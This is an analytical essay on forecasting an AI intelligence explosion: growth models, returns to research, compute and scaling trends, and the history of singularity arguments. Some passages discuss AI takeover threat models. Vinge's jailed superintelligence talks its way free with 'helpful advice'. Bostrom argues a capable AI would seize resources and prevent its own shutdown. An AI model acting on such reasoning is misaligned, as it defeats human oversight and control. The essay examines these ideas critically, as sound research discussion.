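Growth in economic output has slowed less than population growth, so Roodman asked whether output still follows a curve of this kind. His data begin in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on 400 dollars a year each, or 1.6 billion dollars in total, and end in 2019 with 73.6 trillion (all in 1990 dollars). Most people lived near subsistence before 1800, so the output figures for that period mostly reflect estimates of population and add little to the population record.

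Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, set out the model. With y for world output, its rough form is

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here s and δ are constants, and B equals φ − 1. In this model, a shock such as a plague or a lucky invention changes the rest of the path, whereas earlier authors drew a smooth curve and measured how far history deviated from it. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which makes φ about 1.55.

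Starting from its 2019 level, output in the fitted model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That probability allows for the randomness of history, but assumes that the best-fit constants are right and that the equation has the right form, which is the most doubtful assumption.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and using it to predict the next value. Output in 1820 was higher than 95 per cent of the simulated paths, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also in the top tenth, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model allows for. All four values since 1990 were low compared with the simulated paths. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If we continue from there with a φ of 1.55 and no shocks, output becomes infinite in about 2060. Because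 recent growth has been slow, this is later than Roodman's median date and close to the end of his range.

He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast that it will explode in 2047. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by Tom Davidson, explains why growth has been steady since about 1880. In the models Davidson finds most plausible, ideas become harder to find, so the number of researchers must grow exponentially just to keep growth exponential. Growth accelerates only if higher output also leads to more people, which it no longer does. AI might restore this feedback, because a richer economy can buy more machines to do research even if families stay small.

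### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that such an acceleration has begun. He defines a singularity as a boundary after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes economic growth rise sharply. In his model, whether this happens depends mainly on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs.

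In a textbook production function, the effect of more computing on output depends on how easily computers can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that computers and labor start out contributing equally to output, that labor stays fixed, and that the amount of computing grows a millionfold. If the elasticity is 2, which means computers can replace workers fairly easily, output grows about 250,000-fold and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers. If it is 0.5, output only doubles, because the fixed supply of labor limits it.

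According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus used six tests of whether a singularity is approaching. One is whether productivity growth is speeding up, and he found it slowing. Another is whether the share of income that goes to capital is heading toward 100 per cent. He concluded that the tests don't point to a singularity before 2100.

The tests are good evidence that the economy as a whole was not accelerating when he wrote, but they are much weaker as a forecast. If AI speeds up AI research first and the rest of the economy only later, national statistics will not show the acceleration until it is well advanced.

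### Do harder ideas stop the loop?

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known argument for diminishing returns in an essay for *Technology Review*. They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be that complicated, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes.

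His reply limits how much there is to discover, but not how hard it is to discover, since even a short description can take a very long time to find. Both sides also assumed that AI would come through understanding the brain, a route developers have largely bypassed. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert applies the complexity brake to today's AI. He expects AI systems to become central to their own development, but he thinks friction will grow as developers add more agents and computing power, so that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

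Measurements support part of this argument. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared research effort with results in several industries. They found that sustaining the steady doubling of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this work that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

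This settles less than it seems to, because Bloom's researchers were human and their number did not depend on the technology. Let R be research effort and λ the strength of its effect:

dA/dt = k·R^λ·A^φ

If A and R both grow at steady rates, the equation requires that

growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ/(1 − φ)

Economists call this ratio the return to research. If machines do all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A, then the speed of progress is proportional to A^(φ+λ). Growth accelerates if φ + λ is above 1, which is equivalent to a return to research above 1. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas get steadily harder to find, as long as each improvement adds enough research effort to offset the added difficulty.

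For chips, a doubling every two years is growth of about 35 per cent a year, and an 18-fold increase in researchers over some four decades is about 7 per cent a year. The return to research, which is the ratio of those two rates, was about 5. There was no runaway growth because better chips did not produce proportionally more chip designers. If they had, the diminishing returns in Bloom's data would not have prevented it.

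### Models of automated research

Davidson's 2023 model applies this reasoning to AI. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who write better software. *The AI explosion might never happen* summarizes his result. He expects AI to help with AI research somewhat before it transforms the rest of the economy. His median estimate of the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them is 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The interval is wide because the loop may speed up or die out, depending on the return to research.

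In a later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add the loops that run through the economy, in which AI earns money that pays for more chips. They find that growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They write that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads quickly enough.

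The bottleneck that worries most critics is computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers may be of little use if they all have to wait for the same chips. This is Nordhaus's question about substitution, with the same arithmetic, inside a single company. A millionfold increase in researchers would transform progress if researchers could easily substitute for computing power, but otherwise progress might only double. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity of substitution with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

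### The curve in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, brought accelerating curves to a much wider public. One of its forecasting models extrapolates METR's time horizon, which here means the length of task that an AI system completes 80 per cent of the time. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to ordinary exponential growth and about as much to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The accelerating curve corresponds to a φ of 1.15 in the feedback equation.

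The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized this curve in detail in June 2025. The curve starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of four and a half months. The doubling times add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. The starting horizon does not affect this date. When a reader lowered it to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most common arrival year for a superhuman programmer was still 2026.

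The choice of curve greatly affects the forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman programmer would need a horizon of ten years, which is about 16 doublings away if a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching it would take just over six years if the doubling time stays constant and about three if it shrinks. We can't yet tell from the data which curve is right, because the two differ by less than a factor of two after 18 months.

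titotal also found the reasons for the curve weak. The forecasters argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, so progress inside the companies had been accelerating. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make past progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. They also argued that someone who can do a week-long task needs few new skills for a year-long one. titotal doubted this and asked for a measurement. The figure of 10 per cent had no stated source, and the simulations treated it as certain.

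Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared, accepted several points and gave the 10 per cent figure a range of values in an updated model, but he still disagreed about method. The forecasters' best argument still holds. A system that surpasses people at everything could finish a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Unlike an infinite population, an infinite horizon is possible, because it only means that the measure has stopped being useful. This argument supports some upward bend eventually, but it gives no reason to start the bend in 2025 or to set it at 10 per cent.

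### How strong the loop is now

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, denies that there is any feedback loop to measure. He writes that sixty years after Good nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, and that human researchers designed every major advance of 2023 to 2025. His charts are less convincing than this observation. He calculated the line he presents as observed progress from the growth of training compute and a formula that links compute to performance, so it can't bend, whatever AI contributes. He also shows yearly gains on a multiple-choice test falling from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose, but gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

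In 2026 AI companies reported much more AI involvement in research. Cunningham and colleagues collect the evidence:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic's researchers estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by its models, the model's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.
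- OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI programmers grew 100-fold in six months.

All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and more code or computing isn't the same as more progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work, but that no system can yet design its own successor.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, and multiply three quantities:

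return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

Growth accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research, the index points gained as algorithms become more efficient, and the increase in research effort per index point. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. The index rises by about 4.5 points when algorithmic efficiency doubles, or 6.5 points when it grows by a factor of 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms). For growth to accelerate by itself, each index point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

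To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear advantage at the start and a fourfold advantage at the end. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point increased the advantage by 9 per cent. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 50 per cent, short of the required doubling.

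| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of a METR survey of technical workers) | 2% |
| 2-fold (high end of the same survey) | 4% |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's researchers) | 9% |
| 10-fold | 15%, the threshold |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. The fourfold productivity figure is probably too high, which supports the conclusion that the loops are still too weak, but two other inputs count against it. First, the threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, while one estimate they cite is tenfold. With research effort still tripling, the tenfold estimate would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below Anthropic's 9 per cent. Second, the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the gains were growing. If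 productivity had gone from double to fourfold over the last four points alone, each of those points would have added 19 per cent.

In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out either a long, rapid acceleration or one that starts and then stalls. If training a model involves two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process's cost falls to zero. Progress then returns to the speed of the human researchers working on the other process. Acceleration could also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

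Better algorithms may also need ever larger training runs to show their benefits. In that case, software progress can't get far ahead of hardware progress, and the slower loop through chip factories and data centers determines the overall speed. The most useful measurement would be the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on it.

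## How a forecast of progress became an argument about danger

Strong feedback may carry machines far beyond human ability, but its strength doesn't determine whether people would be better or worse off. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil all relied on improvements in computer hardware but drew very different conclusions about what would happen to humanity.

### Vinge's case for alarm

In his 1993 paper, subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, Vinge credited Good with understanding the runaway but complained that he had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". Good had called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He named human extinction as one possible outcome and suspected that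 it might not be the most frightening. He thought minds roughly equal to ours might instead survive only as components of larger machines.

Vinge did not think a ban could prevent this. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

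The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines physically or building rules into them, so that people could use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement would fail. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half minute that passed for the jailers, and would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that also led to his release. Vinge thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version.

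His argument about competition is strong for the many small advances that benefit whoever makes them. It is weaker for a final step that everyone expects to be fatal, because developers gain nothing by winning a race they don't survive. A ban on that step would fail only if some developers doubted the danger or if nobody could tell which step was fatal, though both are quite plausible.

Vinge was also hopeful in the same paper. He thought people could still influence how the change began, and that in the best case they would become their own successors and live for as long as the universe allowed. He had hoped to show that enhancing human minds was safer than building artificial ones, but he gave up on that argument, partly because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He wrote that the future he described fit many of our happiest dreams but, from another angle, looked much like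 his worst case.

### Joy's warning and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described people gaining near immortality by merging with robots. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that he felt sure Kurzweil was understating the danger. Joy found a bleaker view in Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge connected the two Americas, slightly more efficient mammals from the north wiped out almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robots would likewise outbid people for matter, energy and space.

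Joy took these scenarios seriously because of the hardware curve. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to end around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics persuaded him it could continue for another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is about 20 doublings at one every 18 months. He considered this enough to realize "the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

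Joy therefore inferred intelligence from computing power, as the optimists had, although he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine in his own work on software and processors. He also argued that the future would probably turn out worse than they imagined, because software is fragile and engineers tend to overrate their designs. But fragile software is an equally good reason to doubt that intelligent robots would arrive by 2030.

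Joy's warning covered engineered diseases and nanotechnology as well as robots. All three can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. For the overall risk, Joy cited two estimates. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a risk of almost one half.

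Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy's article in October of the same year with *Promise + Peril*. He wrote that in debates about the article, he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangerous technologies were not feasible. These sceptics assumed that progress would continue at its present pace, while Kurzweil expected the pace to keep rising. The law of accelerating returns thus supported Joy's warning as well as Kurzweil's hopes.

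Joy wanted researchers to abandon whole fields such as nanotechnology, a policy he called "relinquishment". Kurzweil objected that this would deny treatments to the sick, amount to economic suicide and leave the dangerous knowledge to terrorists. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. The Extropians, a network of technological optimists around the philosopher Max More, had already published a harsher reply. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) accuses Joy of ignoring earlier work on the subject.

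Kurzweil found some reassurance in the history of computer viruses. Defences had developed as the viruses spread, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected people to respond much more intensely to a threat that could kill on a large scale. He may be right, but defenders against viruses improved by surviving thousands of attacks, so the history of viruses provides little evidence about a threat where people might not recover from the first failure.

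### From the Extropian list to an institute

The Extropians ran an email list where Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, made his own argument from the hardware curve in November 1996. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that the task of getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter minds would take longer to improve themselves. Yudkowsky replied that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Computing power doubles every two years, and once computers do the research it will double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on:

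2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Computing power therefore becomes infinite four years after machines match human researchers. This corresponds to a φ of 2 in the feedback equation.

Hanson (1996) answered that computing power is not the same as intelligence. Another member, Leitl (1996), denied that computing power was still doubling and wrote that computers were already in "the saturation zone", with memory hardly getting faster. The later growth in computing per dollar counts against Leitl, but Hanson's objection still stands. The calculation also leaves out any work that faster thinking can't speed up. If building factories takes one year of the initial two-year cycle and only the other year shrinks, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, but never less than one. Computing power then grows quickly without becoming infinite.

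Yudkowsky also used the argument in a 1996 essay that predicted a singularity by 2021. According to David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete and stopped endorsing either the date or the argument from hardware.

In September 1998, Hanson tried to focus the list on exactly what Vinge was claiming. The collected posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include two objections to the idea that faster processors mean faster progress. One is that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster. The other is that computers became much faster during the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

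Vinge responded by narrowing his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues a little longer, and that it would bring forms of progress that people understand less well than past advances. He left open whether the takeoff from human to superhuman ability would be hard, meaning very fast, or soft. He thought a very hard takeoff most likely, but his second most likely outcome was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson concluded that Vinge held dramatic opinions about timing but did not treat them as part of the idea and was unwilling to defend them.

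Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring AI about sooner. Within a few years, he came to believe that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous unless its designers worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It still stayed close to Kurzweil, who helped start its conferences, the Singularity Summits, in 2006 and sat on its board from 2007 to 2010. At the end of 2012, the institute sold the Summits and its name to Singularity University, a teaching organization that Kurzweil had co-founded. In January 2013, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

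### Three schools of thought

Yudkowsky had separated his argument from Kurzweil's well before the institute changed its name to MIRI. In a short essay on the institute's blog in September 2007 (MIRI, 2007), he sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
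| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what a superhuman one would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
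| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than ours could make still smarter ones, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges far past the human level | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thought the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon, under which nobody can predict what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because researchers who think at the speed of transistors would make progress much faster than the old curve allows. The strong event horizon and the strong intelligence explosion are also hard to combine, since a rapid surge to superintelligence is itself a prediction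 about what lies beyond the horizon.

People did the designing throughout the period that Kurzweil's curve covers. Even if the curve already includes feedback, as he could reply, its growth rate is weak evidence about what would happen if machines replaced those people.

The three schools are more useful for classifying claims than people, because one person can belong to all three. Vinge did in 1993, when he based his forecast on the hardware curve and called an intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity.

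Anyone who warns about superintelligence has to reject the strong event horizon too, because calling a mind dangerous is a prediction about it. Hal Finney, one of the Extropians, had explained in 1998 how a limited prediction might be possible. In the posts collected by Finney and colleagues, he points out that a butterfly avoids large animals, including people, and that this simple model of human behaviour works quite well, since some of those people would try to catch it. In the same way, even if people could understand a superhuman machine no better than an insect understands them, as is often said, they might predict that it would compete with them for resources.

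When the science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, and the conversation went badly. In a later interview, which Horgan published as *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky listed his differences with Kurzweil. He called AI a software problem and said nobody could use Moore's law to predict when it would be solved. He thought life had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is hard to reconcile with steadily accelerating returns. He also doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from merging people with machines, noting that a century passed after the first cars before anyone could begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse. He thought it was false to tell people they were on course for "great and wonderful times" by default.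 By then he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

### The academic versions

The Summits helped to bring the argument into academic philosophy. Chalmers spoke at the one held in New York in 2009, and the invitation led him to write his paper of the following year. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

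1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three claims hold only if nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He writes that the main obstacle is software and that extrapolating hardware trends is "not a good guide". He would be surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but he puts its chance before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

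Chalmers supports the first premise with two general arguments instead of a curve. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do it much faster. His support for the second premise still draws partly on the old trend, since he relies on the familiar fact that computing products soon become obsolete. But he needs only continued improvement, at no particular rate.

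The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He admits that it could fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would then level off at about 21 per cent, however many generations followed, and AI++ would never arrive. Hanson had raised this possibility on the Extropian list in 1996, and it resembles the "fizzle" in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

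Chalmers thought academics had neglected the subject, perhaps because it seemed so speculative. His paper drew 26 commentaries, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

Researchers at the Singularity Institute also moved away from Kurzweil's curves. In an early abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), Salamon and Bostrom wrote only that human-level AI "may be created" this century. The published chapter, *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012), examines the evidence for three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI will probably follow if it comes, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. The chapter does not assume that Moore's law will continue, or that technology follows exponentials rather than S-curves.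 Modis's chapter in the same volume argues that the Singularity cannot happen, but his objections to Kurzweil's exponentials hardly affect Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most influential form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He begins with the history of economic growth, in which the doubling time of world output fell from hundreds of thousands of years among hunter-gatherers to about 900 years among farmers and about six years in the industrial age, but he writes that his case doesn't need to rely on curve-fitting or on extrapolating past growth. He takes his dates instead from surveys of AI experts, whose combined median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, though some of those experts may have relied on growth curves themselves.

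Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not care about people. Whatever its goal, he argued, it would usually have reasons to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. Charts of computing per dollar neither support nor undermine these premises about goals.

The academic authors therefore kept the feedback from the older argument. They dropped the measured trend, the assumption that it would continue, and its conversion into intelligence. Instead, they gave general reasons for thinking that human-level AI is possible, and added the claim that such a machine would not be safe by default.

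### What a date adds

In the interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky described three conceivable worlds in which MIRI's work would be unnecessary. In the first, there is no intelligence explosion and no superintelligence. In the second, the methods experts develop to control weaker AI also work well on stronger systems. In the third, any sufficiently advanced AI is inevitably nice. Denying all three gives the main premises of the risk argument, and Vinge's point about competition adds a reason to expect somebody to build a superintelligence.

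None of these premises contains a date. A superintelligent machine would be just as dangerous if Kurzweil's timetable were wrong by a century, and his hardware curve would not show that the machine was dangerous even if it had been perfectly accurate.

The speed of the takeoff matters more to the argument than its date. People can notice and correct mistakes if AI takes decades to go from human ability to far beyond it, but if it takes days, the designers have to get its goals right the first time.

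Giving a date can weaken the argument about danger, because a missed date may lead people to doubt premises that never depended on it. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and Yudkowsky's original date of 2021 has also passed.

People need some idea of timing, however, to decide how urgent the problem is. If making AI safe takes thirty years of research, somebody who expects human-level AI in 2030 should have started in 2000, while somebody who expects it in 2130 could leave the work to a later generation. Timing also affects whether a pause of a few years would make much difference and which techniques to study, since an AI built soon would probably resemble today's systems.

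Yudkowsky told Horgan that people who can't predict AI's arrival from a graph should consider a wide range of dates, rather than be confident that it is far off. This uncertainty is a good reason to begin safety research early, but it isn't enough to determine how much a government or a company should give up for it. A 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within twenty years would justify very different sacrifices from a 50 per cent chance. People need evidence about timing to choose between such estimates, which is why AI risk forecasters have returned to trend lines.

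## Today's trend lines in compute and capability

AI risk forecasters now rely on four main kinds of curve. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make a model, and scaling laws relate it to how well the model predicts text. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index measure what finished models can do. Moravec and Kurzweil had no such measure, so they had to infer ability from hardware.

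### Training compute

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, drew the first widely known chart of training compute in the blog post *AI and Compute* (2018). They estimated that the number of operations used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced about a sevenfold increase. They attributed the growth to larger budgets and to chips working in parallel, and thought it could well continue for a few more years.

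The growth in training computation shown in OpenAI's 2018 chart slowed almost at once. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas continuing the trend would have required more than 500 times as much. The chart tracked record-setting training runs over only five years and ended with game-playing programs that used unusually large amounts of computation, which made the line steep.

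Epoch AI has since built a much longer series that covers hundreds of models. For a language model, its researchers usually start from

C ≈ 6·N·D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If a developer keeps these numbers secret, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice.

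In 2024 Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 used five years earlier, or growth of a little over fourfold a year.

Epoch AI considers its more confident estimates accurate to within a factor of about three. Others could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because the leading companies stopped publishing details around 2023. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a threefold error shifts a point by about nine months. That has little effect on a fifteen-year trend, but it matters a good deal when judging whether growth sped up last year.

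Rising spending is the largest cause of the growth in training compute. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training a leading model had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so the two together account for growth of 3.6-fold a year. Longer training runs probably account for much of the rest. Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra and Davidson left the length of runs out of their models.

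Training budgets can't grow 2.4-fold a year for long. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines the limits set by electricity, chip production, data and delays inside the hardware, and estimates that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030 if somebody paid for them. The forecast is based on physical limits over six years and doesn't assume a general law of progress.

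Training compute has also become a poorer guide to which model is better. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 in 2025 than the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had found that it could gain more at that point from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A chart of the largest training runs would show a pause at GPT-5.

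### Scaling laws

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gave forecasters a reason to care about compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. With the best choice of model size, the loss followed a power law in compute:

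L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is small, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the loss would fall by about 7 per cent a year. The steady yearly progress therefore comes from the exponential growth of compute, which the law does not explain.

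Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found a different formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term, 1.69, is a floor set by the unpredictability of text itself. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the data grow. Hoffmann's team concluded that developers had been building models too large for their training data. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, did better than DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute.

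By this formula, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes 100 times the compute, it would fall to 1.81. The simple power law, applied from the same starting point, gives 1.54, which is below Hoffmann's floor. So even here, two formulas that fit a limited range of experiments give different predictions outside it. The floor is also uncertain: Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the published data in 2024, put it at 1.82, and judged the original error bars far too narrow.

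Scaling laws are the best-tested regularity in this field, but they predict loss rather than ability. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, though the formulas don't show how low the loss must be for a model to do a scientist's job.

El Louadi argues that scaling laws are evidence against an intelligence explosion. If AI had begun to improve itself past some threshold, he says, the smooth curves would have shown a break, and they show none over six powers of ten. But a scaling law relates loss to compute for a given method, so it would stay smooth even if AI systems helped people find better methods or pay for more compute. Detecting acceleration requires plotting progress against time.

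### How METR measures a time horizon

METR charted the trend in AI models' time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people.

METR first pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security experts to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on every task several times. The chance of success, p, usually falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to it, which can be written as

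p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h the model's horizon and b the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model completes a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon, and its 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line to get the doubling time.

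A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured many of the models again.

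| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
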